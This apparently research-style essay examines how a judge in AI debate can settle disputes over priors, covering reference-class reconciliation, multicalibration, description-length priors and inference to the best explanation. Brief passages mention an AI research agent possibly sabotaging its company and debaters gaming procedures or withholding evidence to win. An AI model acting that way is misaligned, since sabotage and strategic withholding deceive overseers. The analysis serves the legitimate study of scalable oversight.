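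Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by more than 10 points on 300 candidates, and Bob's is higher for all of them. His predictions for this class average 37.5% and hers average 10%. In the records, 96 of the 300 (32%) won approval. Alice's average is 22 points too low and Bob's is 5.5 points too high, so the procedure adds 22 points to each of Alice's predictions in the class. The class is 15% of the population, so this lowers her Brier score by 0.15 × 0.22², or about 0.007, from 0.090 to 0.083.

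| Round | Class in dispute | Alice's average | Bob's average | Measured rate | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 candidates | 10% | 37.5% | 32% | Alice +22 points |
| 2 | 150 candidates | 32% | 50% | 44% | Alice +12 points |

After the second round, the models are within 10 points of each other everywhere, so the procedure stops. If the drug in the original debate belongs with the 150 candidates in the last row, Alice's prior for it is now 44%. With the agreed Bayes factor of 4, her posterior is 76% and Bob's is 80%. They began with opposite verdicts on the drug and now agree, and the judge had to check only two counts.

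Disagreements of this kind are common in practice. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three validated scores for heart disease risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Roth and colleagues explain that equally accurate models can disagree like this because each is the best of a restricted family, such as decision trees of limited depth. Their procedure can produce a model outside both families. So when two equally accurate models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved.

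The amount of data this takes does not depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use. Roth and Tolbert estimate that it would take about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases for two fairly good models, with Brier scores of at most 0.1, to agree within 5 points on 95% of cases. These figures leave out constant factors. With the constants in the formula above, the limit would be 25,600 rounds, but that is still little computation, and most pairs of models should need far fewer. The number of cases is the more serious obstacle. Insurers and hospitals have tens of thousands of records, but there are not 34,000 drugs with a particular mechanism to learn from.

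### Limits of reconciliation

The measurements must come from cases that neither model was trained on, because a model can fit old cases closely and still predict new ones badly. Such cases are hard to find when the debaters are language models that have read decades of news about drug approvals. They would probably have to be decisions made after the models' training ended, and there may be few of these.

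The procedure guarantees that the models will roughly agree, but not that they will be right. In the worked example, Alice's model ends up predicting 32% for the 150 candidates that Bob's model put at 25%. The counts imply that their actual approval rate was 20%, so both models are too high. The procedure doesn't correct this because the predictions are only 7 points apart. Roth and colleagues give a deeper example about rain. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. No record of the weather could distinguish these worlds. In the second world, two forecasters who both say 50% every day would agree with each other and be wrong every day.

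Approximate agreement may not be enough for a verdict either. If Alice's corrected prior were 18% and Bob's 22%, they would be 4 points apart but on opposite sides of the judge's 20% threshold. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that addresses this by making the models agree on the best action in each case as well as on the probabilities.

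Two reconciled models can also still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% in dispute. They cannot say what Kasey's true probability is, but they can promise that few people are in the same position. With so few cases, an institution could refer them to a panel of experts or give each person the benefit of the doubt.

This answer works better for a hospital than for a debate. People are more likely to debate a case if it is contested, so debated cases may well include unusually many like Kasey's. A debater could even create such a case. Suppose Bob submits a model that copies Alice's predictions for every candidate except the one under debate, to which it gives 50%. The models disagree on only one case in 2,000, so the procedure stops immediately and corrects nothing. The judge could make this harder by having both debaters submit their models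 before they learn which drug they will debate.

Most seriously, the parties must agree on a population. The formula for the improvement contains μ, the class's share of all cases, and Δ, which depends on how often the outcome occurred in the class. Neither has a value until someone decides which cases count. The case of Charles Shonubi shows how hard this can be. Customs officers at Kennedy Airport caught Shonubi with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried over eight trips. The government's statistician used the loads of other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Chang and colleagues point out that he could have used smugglers caught anywhere, or even toll booth operators, since that was Shonubi's job. A court could test rival rules on other smugglers whose loads officers had weighed. But all of those trips ended in arrest,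 unlike Shonubi's first seven, and arrest records cannot show whether successful smugglers carry as much as those who get caught.

Disputes over one-off events are even harder to settle. One example is the question in Buhl's safety case of whether an AI research agent will sabotage its company's work. Alice might start from earlier AI systems that companies have deployed, and Bob from human employees with similar access. Each class could have a good record, and each debater could have an excellent model of it. But the models cover different things and make competing predictions only about the new agent. A class containing only that agent has a measurable sabotage rate, either 0% or 100%, but the judge will learn it only after the agent has or has not committed sabotage.

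When people object that a case is unique because the records leave something out, Roth and colleagues reply that it can be added to the records. Their guarantee holds even if the description of each person includes the position of every molecule in their body. This answers the complaint that a model has ignored a relevant feature, since a richer description needs no more data, but it does not help when there are no other cases to describe.

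### Getting many classes right at once

Alice's corrections improved her Brier score, but her model now predicts 284 approvals among the 2,000 candidates, when there were 200. Her original 10% was exactly right for the population as a whole. The procedure raised her predictions for 300 candidates and did not change the rest, because Bob's predictions for those candidates were close enough to hers.

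Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with this. A multicalibrated model is approximately calibrated on every class in a chosen list, including classes that overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) explains that adjusting each class separately fails when classes overlap, because correcting one can spoil another. The remedy is to go through the list repeatedly, correcting any class that is off. The argument about squared error applies again, so this process must also end. In the example, the list could include the class of all candidates, the class of those with Bob's mechanism, and the class of those from inexperienced companies. A single model would then have to satisfy both Alice's and Bob's figures as constraints, and the judge would not have to choose between them.

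Researchers already use the idea to judge how reliable AI systems are. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adjusts a predictor of whether a language model's answer is correct, so that its predictions are reliable on average within each of several groups, such as questions about medicine.

Multicalibration weakens the case for a single privileged class, but it does not determine a single prediction for each individual. As Roth and Tolbert note, two models can both be multicalibrated on the same list of classes and still disagree about many individuals, in which case the reconciliation procedure must add the classes on which they disagree. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that the method can also overlook any group that nobody identified beforehand. Rare classes need more data, so the drug that is the only one of its kind remains a problem.

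### Choosing where predictions should be calibrated

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which simplifies a situation into a description and then turns that description into a number. When doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the rate. Höltgen thinks she could rightly treat 87% as her own risk if she understood it as the result of a method. Other doctors could describe her differently and get another number, and neither number would be the true one.

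A good method makes predictions that are calibrated on the sets of events that matter to the person using it. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of events in it that occur. Calibration in this sense is useful for making decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes one unit of annoyance and getting caught in the rain without one causes three. It then makes sense to carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days above 25% and on the days below it, a person can work out in advance exactly how much annoyance this policy will cause in total. They can therefore choose a method that is calibrated on the sets that affect their decisions without asking which reference class tomorrow really belongs to.

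For Alice and Bob, this seems at first only to replace the choice of reference class with the choice of a set on which to test calibration. On the set of all 2,000 candidates, Alice's original model is perfectly calibrated, predicting 200 approvals, and Bob's is close, predicting about 215. Calibration on that set therefore cannot decide between a prior of 10% and one of 50%. On the set of 150 candidates with good mechanisms, Alice's model predicts 15 approvals and Bob's predicts 75. There were 66, so Bob's is much better. Whether Alice's model passes thus depends on which of them chooses the set. Höltgen accepts that calibration should not be the only standard.

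Still, the new choice is easier than the old one. A person's purposes can give them a reason to care about a set, and those purposes need not favour either answer. An investor who puts the same amount into every candidate with this mechanism wants predictions that add up correctly for those candidates. Someone who funds candidates of all kinds cares about the total, and also wants to know which ones to drop. With multicalibration, they often don't have to choose between the sets. So Höltgen is largely right that, for people who make many similar decisions, the remaining problem is a practical question about what they need predictions for.

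The argument is much weaker for a judge with one question to decide. Höltgen acknowledges that for a few grave decisions, such as a choice of cancer treatment, we can't expect predictions to be calibrated on so small a set. Good calibration in the past still gives some reason to trust the next prediction, and Höltgen supports this with a result about sampling. If a method's average error across a population is 20 points, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 5 points. But the inference from sample to population works only if the new case belongs to the same population as the old ones and the sample is unbiased. Alice doubts that both conditions hold for a drug with a new mechanism.

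### Which disputes a judge can have measured

A judge can first ask both debaters for the rule behind their number. "Use the rate for the mechanism" and "use the rate for all candidates" are both rules that give predictions for thousands of other drugs. If both debaters accept a population that includes the disputed drug, and there are enough outcomes that neither has used, the judge can have the rules tested against each other on those outcomes. This suits debate well because each round reduces to one class and one count, which even a weak judge can check.

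Roth and colleagues describe a version that would suit a series of debates. They reserve a set of cases for testing a model, and anyone can challenge the model by naming a class of cases. If the class is large and the model's average prediction for it is clearly wrong, the model is corrected; otherwise the challenge fails. Random noise in the answers keeps challengers from learning too much about the reserved cases, so the same data can be used for a very large number of challenges. A debater who thought everyone was using the wrong reference class could then prove it, and later debates would start from the corrected model.

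The judge cannot do this for the mechanism with only eight earlier candidates, at least until more have finished their trials. A wider rule, such as trusting the records of small classes of drugs in general, might be testable, but Alice could deny that this mechanism resembles the others. The judge also cannot do it for the AI research agent, where the debaters have no common population. In both cases, the judge can still check every figure and report how the answer changes with the class.

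Many disputes will fall between these extremes, because a debater who is hurt by the measured rates can argue that they come from the wrong population. Suppose Alice argues that older approvals no longer count because regulators adopted stricter rules last year. If regulators have since decided on several hundred candidates, the judge can measure the rates again using only those. If they have decided on only six, the debaters will have to argue about how well the old rates still apply, which is again a disagreement about priors.

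## Disputes over which hypothesis is simpler

When there are no more cases to count, a debater can still argue that one hypothesis deserves a higher prior because it is simpler. This seems to avoid the trouble with reference classes, since the prior would depend only on the hypotheses themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that "simplicity" is vague and that its relevance to decisions is obscure. Of the several explanatory virtues, simplicity is the one mathematicians have done most to quantify, by measuring how long a description each hypothesis needs. This makes the term precise, but the length depends on the language used for the description.

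### Measuring simplicity by length

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 zeros and ones. The first repeats 0001 over and over, so a one-line loop prints it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones but no other pattern, so its shortest program is shorter than the sequence but much longer than the loop.

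In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior. Imagine feeding coin flips, as zeros and ones, into a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program *p* is 2 to the power of minus its length. The Solomonoff prior for a string *x* adds up these chances for every program whose output starts with *x*:

$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

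Here *U* is the universal computer and |*p*| is the length of the program in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from summing to more than 1. The probability of a next symbol is the prior for the string with that symbol added, divided by the prior for the string so far. The rule gives each hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-K}$, where *K* is the length of its shortest description, so every extra bit halves the prior. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) adapts this weighting to rank hypotheses with language models, since nobody can compute the full sum over infinitely many programs.

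Two-part minimum description length is a more practical relative. It selects the hypothesis *H* with the smallest total

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to state the data with its help. For a hypothesis that gives the data a probability, the second term is −log₂ *P*(*D* | *H*), so improbable data take more bits to state. If the prior for *H* is proportional to $2^{-L(H)}$, the hypothesis with the smallest total is also the one with the highest posterior. A Bayes factor of 2 is one bit of evidence, and the drug trial, with its factor of 4, supplied two.

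Grünwald's third sequence shows the trade-off. If the hypothesis is that the coin is fair, the data takes 10,000 bits to encode. If the hypothesis is that one flip in five gives a one, the data takes about 7,219 bits, plus another 14 to state how many ones there are, so the total is more than 2,700 bits shorter. With 40 flips, eight of them ones, the fair coin takes 40 bits and the biased coin about 35. A language in which bias takes ten more bits to express would reverse the second result but not the first.

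### How the language changes the odds

The standard reply to worries about language is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently. For any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant *c* such that, for all data *D*,

$$\lvert K_1(D) - K_2(D) \rvert \le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for the second language, written in the first. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program in the second language gives a program in the first that prints the same data. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the data. The same works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. Marcus Hutter, a leading proponent of Solomonoff's approach, calls Kolmogorov complexity "a universal objective measure" in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*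 (2011).

The problem is that adding a constant to a hypothesis's length multiplies its probability by a factor. Suppose Alice defends hypothesis A and measures length in language 1, while Bob defends hypothesis B and measures length in language 2. The lengths are made up for illustration, and each is the shortest possible in its language.

| | Length of A | Length of B | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
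| Language 1 | 100 bits | 120 bits | about a million to 1 for A |
| Language 2 | 130 bits | 110 bits | about a million to 1 for B |

In language 1, A is 20 bits shorter than B, so its prior is 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times B's. In language 2, B has the same advantage. Alice, who uses language 1, needs 20 bits of evidence for B to reach even odds, and Bob, who uses language 2, needs 20 bits for A. With less evidence than that, Alice favors A and Bob favors B. However much evidence they share, Alice's odds for A remain about a trillion times Bob's. In the drug dispute, the debaters' odds differed by only a factor of nine, or a little over three bits.

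All of this is consistent with the invariance theorem, which holds for these two hypotheses with a constant of 30. Real interpreters can take thousands of bits, so the theorem permits much larger swings. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that if two people choose their languages first and then study longer and longer sequences, their measures of complexity per symbol converge. But if they start with one particular sequence and then choose languages, the difference "can be literally anything".

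Bob can easily produce such a difference on purpose. He can take language 1, let a single 0 stand for hypothesis B, and put a 1 in front of every existing description. The new language can still express everything the old one could, but B now takes one bit and A takes 101, so the odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 for B.

A judge can block this trick by making the debaters agree on a language before they see the question. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) cites a textbook in which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David reach a similar conclusion about machine learning. They found no inherent difference in how well short and long hypotheses generalise to new cases, and their guarantees hold for any language chosen independently of the data. Agreeing on a language in advance is a good rule for a debate, but the debaters could still choose either language 1 or language 2.

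### What debaters can prove about length

Once the language is fixed, debate works well for claims that a short program for some data exists. If Alice says that a program of at most 100 bits outputs the data, she can exhibit it. The judge counts its bits, runs it and compares its output with the data, which proves an upper bound on the data's complexity. If she also says that no shorter program exists, Bob can refute her by exhibiting one. He does not have to explain how he found it, and the judge does not have to understand how it works.

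But Bob's failure to find a shorter program does not prove that none exists. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for all data. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. Such strings exist, because there are more long strings than short programs. But a program of little more than 10,000 bits would then have printed the string, so its complexity could not be above a million bits.

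For the same reason, not every shortest program can be proved to be the shortest. If each one had such a proof, a computer could calculate the complexity by searching through all possible proofs. Trying all the shorter programs does not work in general either, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which. The judge could instead ask for the shortest program that finishes within an hour. That is computable, but there are about 10³⁶ candidate programs shorter than 120 bits.

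A debate about simplicity compares the shortest descriptions the debaters have found. This may be good enough when the debaters are equally skilled and one description is much shorter than the other. It is less reliable when mathematicians have studied one hypothesis for decades and the other is new, because the new one may have a short description that nobody has found yet. A debater who finds a shorter description of the opponent's hypothesis also has no reason to reveal it.

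A debater might also make a hypothesis look short by leaving things out. "This mechanism works" is brief in English, but a program would have to spell out what a mechanism is and what approval data to expect. Two-part description length guards against this by adding the length of the hypothesis to the length of the data described with its help, so whatever the hypothesis fails to predict lengthens the second part. The judge should compare these totals and require each debater's description to reproduce all the agreed data. Few debates about drugs or AI agents involve hypotheses precise enough for this, although debate theorists have considered priors over very large written hypotheses.

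### Whether the choice of language matters in the long run

Defenders of simplicity priors often reply that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. Every Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every computable pattern, so two people who use different languages satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition for their predictions to merge if a computable process produces the data. Sterkenburg also gives a bound that holds for every sequence. If a forecaster averages the predictions of many hypotheses, giving hypothesis *i* an initial weight *w*(*i*) and updating the weights by Bayes' rule, the forecaster's total logarithmic penalty exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by at most −log₂ *w*(*i*) bits.

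If language 1 gives A a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a forecaster using it can do at most 100 bits worse than someone who trusted A from the beginning. In language 2 the limit is 130 bits. The extra 30 bits hardly matter to a forecaster who will predict millions of symbols. But a judge who has to decide once, with 15 bits of evidence, can't use the bound to choose a language.

It is also doubtful that simplicity explains this long-run success. The guarantee holds because the prior includes every computable pattern. Sterkenburg points out that one can define the same family of priors as weighted averages, without mentioning program length. In *Universal prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg had already concluded that Solomonoff's theory does not justify a preference for simple explanations.

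Nobody can calculate a Solomonoff prior, so defenders recommend computable approximations. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that this answer conflicts with their appeal to convergence. Exact Solomonoff priors based on different languages converge, but computable approximations to them need not, so defenders who rely on approximations can no longer promise that the choice of language will eventually stop mattering.

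The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable prediction method fails to learn some computable pattern. For any program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones, one can build a sequence by always adding whichever symbol the program considers no more likely than the other. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so its pattern is computable, but the predictor never learns it. An AI debater is a program, so there is a computable pattern it never learns either. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable method, one can find a universal computer that makes it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal method. Alice and Bob could therefore both correctly say that they are approximating the ideal.

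### Natural languages and past success

Another defence is that some languages are more natural than others. Bob's language, with its one-bit name for his own hypothesis, is contrived. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with the invented word "grue", which applies to things first observed before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. In a language with a word for grue but none for green, "all emeralds are grue" is a shorter hypothesis than the claim that all emeralds are green. Neth contrasts natural universal computers with "gruesome" ones, which have similar oddities built in.

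This is the most useful defence for a judge. If A has a much shorter known description in every programming language in common use, Bob should have to explain why anyone would use his language. But two ordinary languages can still differ by 20 bits, and the theory treats all universal languages alike. Any argument that one language is more natural has to come from outside the theory. Sterkenburg thinks such arguments look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns over others.

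The philosopher John Norton, whose view Sterkenburg discusses, holds that short descriptions are a guide to truth only if the language suits the facts of the domain. Debaters can therefore argue about whether a language suits the facts. If Bob prefers language 2 because its basic terms correspond to real chemical processes, Alice can challenge the chemistry and the judge can look at the evidence. When they run out of relevant facts, though, they are arguing about a prior again, because every way of assigning description lengths corresponds to a probability distribution in which hypotheses with shorter descriptions are more probable. Saying that a hypothesis is simpler in one's own language amounts to saying that one's prior favours it.

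The third defence is that preferring simplicity has worked. Neural networks provide some recent evidence for this. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and looked at which functions it computed. A function's probability fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, which they estimated with a standard compression algorithm. If real data have simple structure too, this would help explain why trained networks predict new cases so well.

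Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but denies that it supports a universal simplicity prior. The finding concerns one bias, measured by one family of compression methods, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data that bias suits. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) describes patterns that are simple but have low probability, and concludes that this somewhat weakens the case for simpler hypotheses.

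Even so, past success is the most useful defence of a choice of language in debate. If Alice and Bob each fix a language in advance, a judge could take several hundred settled scientific questions and count how often the shorter hypothesis in each language turned out to be right. But Bob can deny that the settled questions resemble the present one, as in disputes over reference classes.

### Simplicity as protection against overfitting

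People also prefer simple hypotheses because they are less prone to overfitting, a reason that holds even if the world is not simple. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every point in a small sample, but it will overfit, following the random noise as well as the pattern, and so predict new points badly. A simpler curve that misses some of the points often predicts better.

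Grünwald gives the example of data that follow an exponential curve with some noise. No polynomial, such as a straight line or a parabola, matches this curve exactly. Minimum description length still selects a simple polynomial when there are few points and more complicated ones as points accumulate, and the selected polynomials get closer to the real curve. Grünwald therefore calls the preference for simplicity a strategy, which can be "clever" or "stupid" but cannot be true or false. Someone can follow it while believing the truth is extremely complicated.

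This kind of simplicity belongs to a whole class of hypotheses, and the relevant measure is how many different patterns the class can fit. The usual measure for rules that sort cases into two groups is the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases that the class can sort in every possible way. If this number is *d*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on *m* randomly drawn cases is within about

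$$c\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

of its error rate on new cases from the same source, for some constant *c*. A more flexible class therefore needs more data before its apparent success means much.

Unlike description length, this measure does not change when someone rewrites the hypotheses in another language. It can also differ sharply from a count of adjustable numbers. The class of sine curves has only one, the frequency, but its VC dimension is infinite because a fast enough wave can separate any sample. In an example Grünwald describes, researchers generated samples of four points from one of two models of how people perceive brightness, each with two adjustable numbers, and then fitted both models to the samples. The other, more flexible model fitted better in 67% of trials. A judge could rerun such a simulation without an opinion on which model is true.

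Sterkenburg uses results like these to defend trading some fit for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. The trade lowers the bound on error substantially if the truth is simple and raises it only slightly otherwise. One example has 100 classes of rules, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th class, a method that penalises the more flexible classes has an error bound about half as large as that of a method without penalties. If the best rule appears only in the last class, the bound is 2% or 3% larger.

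Counting the bits needed to specify a reference class gives a judge a principled way to respond to a debater who searches for a convenient one. Picking one class out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Suppose the chosen class contains 4 approvals among 8 candidates. That record favours a 50% approval rate over a 10% rate by a factor of about 60, or 6 bits, which is too little to offset the 10 bits used to specify the class. A record of 40 approvals among 80 candidates provides about 59 bits, which is more than enough.

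But this argument gives the judge no reason to prefer A to B. If Alice and Bob each wrote down a single hypothesis before seeing the data, neither could have fitted it to the noise, and the longer one deserves no penalty for overfitting. The guarantees also assume that old and new cases are random draws from the same source, so they do not apply to a one-off question about a new kind of AI agent. Sterkenburg leaves open how far the argument covers modern neural networks, which can predict well even when they fit their training data perfectly and have no explicit penalty for complexity.

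Human judges may not distinguish the two reasons for preferring a simpler hypothesis. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* that people tend to choose the simpler of two explanations for uncertain data, much as statistical theories that penalise flexibility predict. They kept doing so when it hurt their performance, while certain artificial neural networks did not. A debater can therefore gain with a human judge just by calling a hypothesis simple. The judge should ask whether the debater chose the hypothesis after looking at the data and, if so, from how many alternatives. If the debater fixed it beforehand, its simplicity counts only as a reason for a higher prior, and the debater needs to name and defend the language used to measure that simplicity.

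## Judging between rival explanations of the same evidence

Debaters argue that a hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rival does, and simplicity is rarely the only reason they give. Philosophers call this reasoning inference to the best explanation, after a 1965 article by Gilbert Harman. *Inferring and Explaining* quotes Harman's definition, on which a person infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Two astronomers thought an unseen planet was a better explanation than a failure of Newton's theory, and others soon found the planet, Neptune.

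The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models tend to produce explanations that are lovely but not likely, because training rewards text that people find compelling. Debate training also rewards whatever persuades the judge, so a judge needs to know when the features that make an explanation attractive also make it more probable.

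### A factory that changed two things at once

Suppose 6% of the valves a factory makes are defective. Over one weekend, the managers switch to a new steel supplier and retrain the machine operators. The next month, the defect rate is 3% on both the day shift and the night shift. Alice argues that only the new steel reduced defects, and Bob argues that only the retraining did. They agree on every figure in the factory's records. Going back to the old steel for a month would help show who is right, but the old supplier has closed.

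Each debater can appeal to several explanatory virtues, the features by which people compare explanations.

| Virtue | Meaning | Where it mainly enters Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the evidence | The hypothesis makes the observed facts probable | Likelihood |
| Precision | It makes definite predictions and rules a lot out | Likelihood |
| Scope | It covers many different kinds of fact | Likelihood for facts already observed, prior for the rest |
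| Simplicity | It needs few causes or a short description | Prior |
| Fit with background knowledge | It agrees with what people already have reason to believe | Prior |
| Fruitfulness | It leads to new discoveries | Likelihood, once the discoveries arrive |

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, show how such virtues fall out of Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *H* and facts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, known together as *x*, the log posterior is, up to a constant that is the same for every hypothesis,

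$$\sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid H) + \log \frac{P(x \mid H)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid H)} + \log P(H)$$

The first term, descriptiveness, measures how well the hypothesis predicts each fact separately. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better it predicts the facts together than its separate predictions would suggest. These two terms add up to the log-likelihood, and the third is the log prior.

In the factory, suppose Bob's hypothesis gives each shift a 60% chance of halving its defects. Different instructors trained the two shifts, so their results are independent and the chance that both halve their defects is 36%. Alice's hypothesis gives each shift only a 50% chance, but both shifts use the same steel, so if it suits one it usually suits the other, and the chance that both halve their defects is 45%. Although Bob's hypothesis better predicts each shift's result taken separately, Alice's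 better predicts the two together, so the Bayes factor favours hers by 45 to 36, or 1.25.

The split between descriptiveness and co-explanation depends on how people record the facts. If the factory recorded its total defects and the difference between the shifts, instead of a rate for each shift, some of the co-explanation could become descriptiveness, but the sum would stay the same, so a judge should look at the total. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists give too much weight to co-explanation and too little to simplicity. A secret plot links all the facts, but only by adding many hidden connections, each of which lowers the theory's prior.

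### Virtues that debate can test

Debaters can investigate how well an explanation fits the evidence. If Bob doubts that new steel would halve defects on both shifts 45% of the time, they can check how often this happened in factories that changed only their steel. This may not settle the matter, but it narrows the dispute from a general claim about good explanations to a claim about frequencies.

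Precision also raises a hypothesis's likelihood when its prediction comes true. In a variant of the case, Alice says in advance that the new rate will be between 2.5% and 3.5%, as it was for the supplier's other customers. Bob says only that it will fall, and spreads his probability evenly from 0% to 6%. Alice's range is a sixth as wide as Bob's, so a rate of 3% favours her hypothesis by a factor of 6. A rate of 4.5% would have refuted it. Alice earned her advantage by taking that risk, and she should not also claim a higher prior for being precise, because that would count her precision twice. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that some statisticians recommend the opposite, starting from the least precise hypothesis because it assumes the least.

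Scope is harder to classify. Alice's hypothesis also implies that defects should have fallen at a second factory that bought the same steel. If the judge can see that factory's records, they affect the likelihood like any other evidence. Without records, the wider scope gives no reason to believe her, because a claim about both factories cannot be more probable than the part about one factory. People seem to sense this when they prefer narrow explanations. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe an experiment in which participants compared explanations for why a woman called Lois painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug to the one that she was obsessive-compulsive, which would imply many other behaviours that nobody had observed.

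Another test comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives the data minus its complexity. This score is two-part description length with the sign reversed. In a debate, Bob could cast doubt on whether Alice's evidence is about steel by showing that replacing "steel" with "lubricant" throughout her argument leaves every prediction unchanged.

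### Virtues that act through the prior

The judge also needs priors to compare the hypotheses. Suppose Alice uses industry records, in which 30% of supplier changes and 20% of retraining programmes bring a real improvement. Bob uses records from this company's other factories, where the figures are 20% and 30%. If the two changes succeed or fail independently, the prior for "only the steel helped" is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, for Alice and 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, for Bob. Suppose they also agree that defects would halve on both shifts 80% of the time if both changes helped and 2% if neither did.

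| What helped | Alice's prior | Bob's prior | Likelihood | Alice's posterior | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the steel | 24% | 14% | 0.45 | 50% | 30% |
| Only the retraining | 14% | 24% | 0.36 | 23% | 41% |
| Both | 6% | 6% | 0.80 | 22% | 23% |
| Neither | 56% | 56% | 0.02 | 5% | 5% |

Alice and Bob agree on every likelihood but disagree about which explanation is best, because they disagree about whether to use the industry or the company as the reference class. Talking about explanations has not resolved that disagreement.

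The table also gives a modest justification for simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. "Both" has the lowest prior because it requires two things to have gone right. This penalty is only as reliable as the base rates it comes from, and here the better fit of "both" almost makes up for it. When a debater appeals to simplicity, the judge can ask whether the claim rests on a calculation like this one. Norton argues more generally in *Epistemic Virtues* that virtues such as simplicity stand in for background facts, and that those facts provide the actual justification. If so, a debater who calls an explanation simple should be able to name them.

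Sometimes researchers may have no agreed facts to point to. In a paper on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task. Each team produced a seemingly valid explanation of the same network, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent with each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to choose between such explanations by stated virtues instead of personal taste. They list three measures of simplicity (the number of entities, the length of the description and the length of the shortest program) and accept that these may rank explanations differently. Defining the measures makes a team's choice explicit, but two teams can still choose different ones.

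### Van Fraassen's objections

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation we have may be "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, restates the point, arguing that even if the best possible explanation of any evidence were always true, people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, and the true one may not be among them.

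AI debate makes this worse because the debaters usually argue for only two answers. Suppose the month after the changes was unusually dry, and dry air reduces defects. If that raises the chance that defects would halve on both shifts without the steel or the retraining from 2% to 20%, "neither" becomes the most probable explanation for Alice, at 35%, and "only the steel" drops to 34%. Neither debater has a reason to mention the weather, because it wouldn't help either of them win.

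Lipton suggested adding "none of the above" to the list, so that one candidate must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this candidate is too vague to predict anything and so will rank low as an explanation. A judge using probabilities can still give it a likelihood, but that number will be close to a guess, and much may depend on it. Lipton and Alan Musgrave also proposed accepting the best explanation only if it is good enough, though there is no settled test for that. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, would let people infer that the best explanation is true only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. This suits debate, because a judge could make both sides list other possible causes before arguing for their own.

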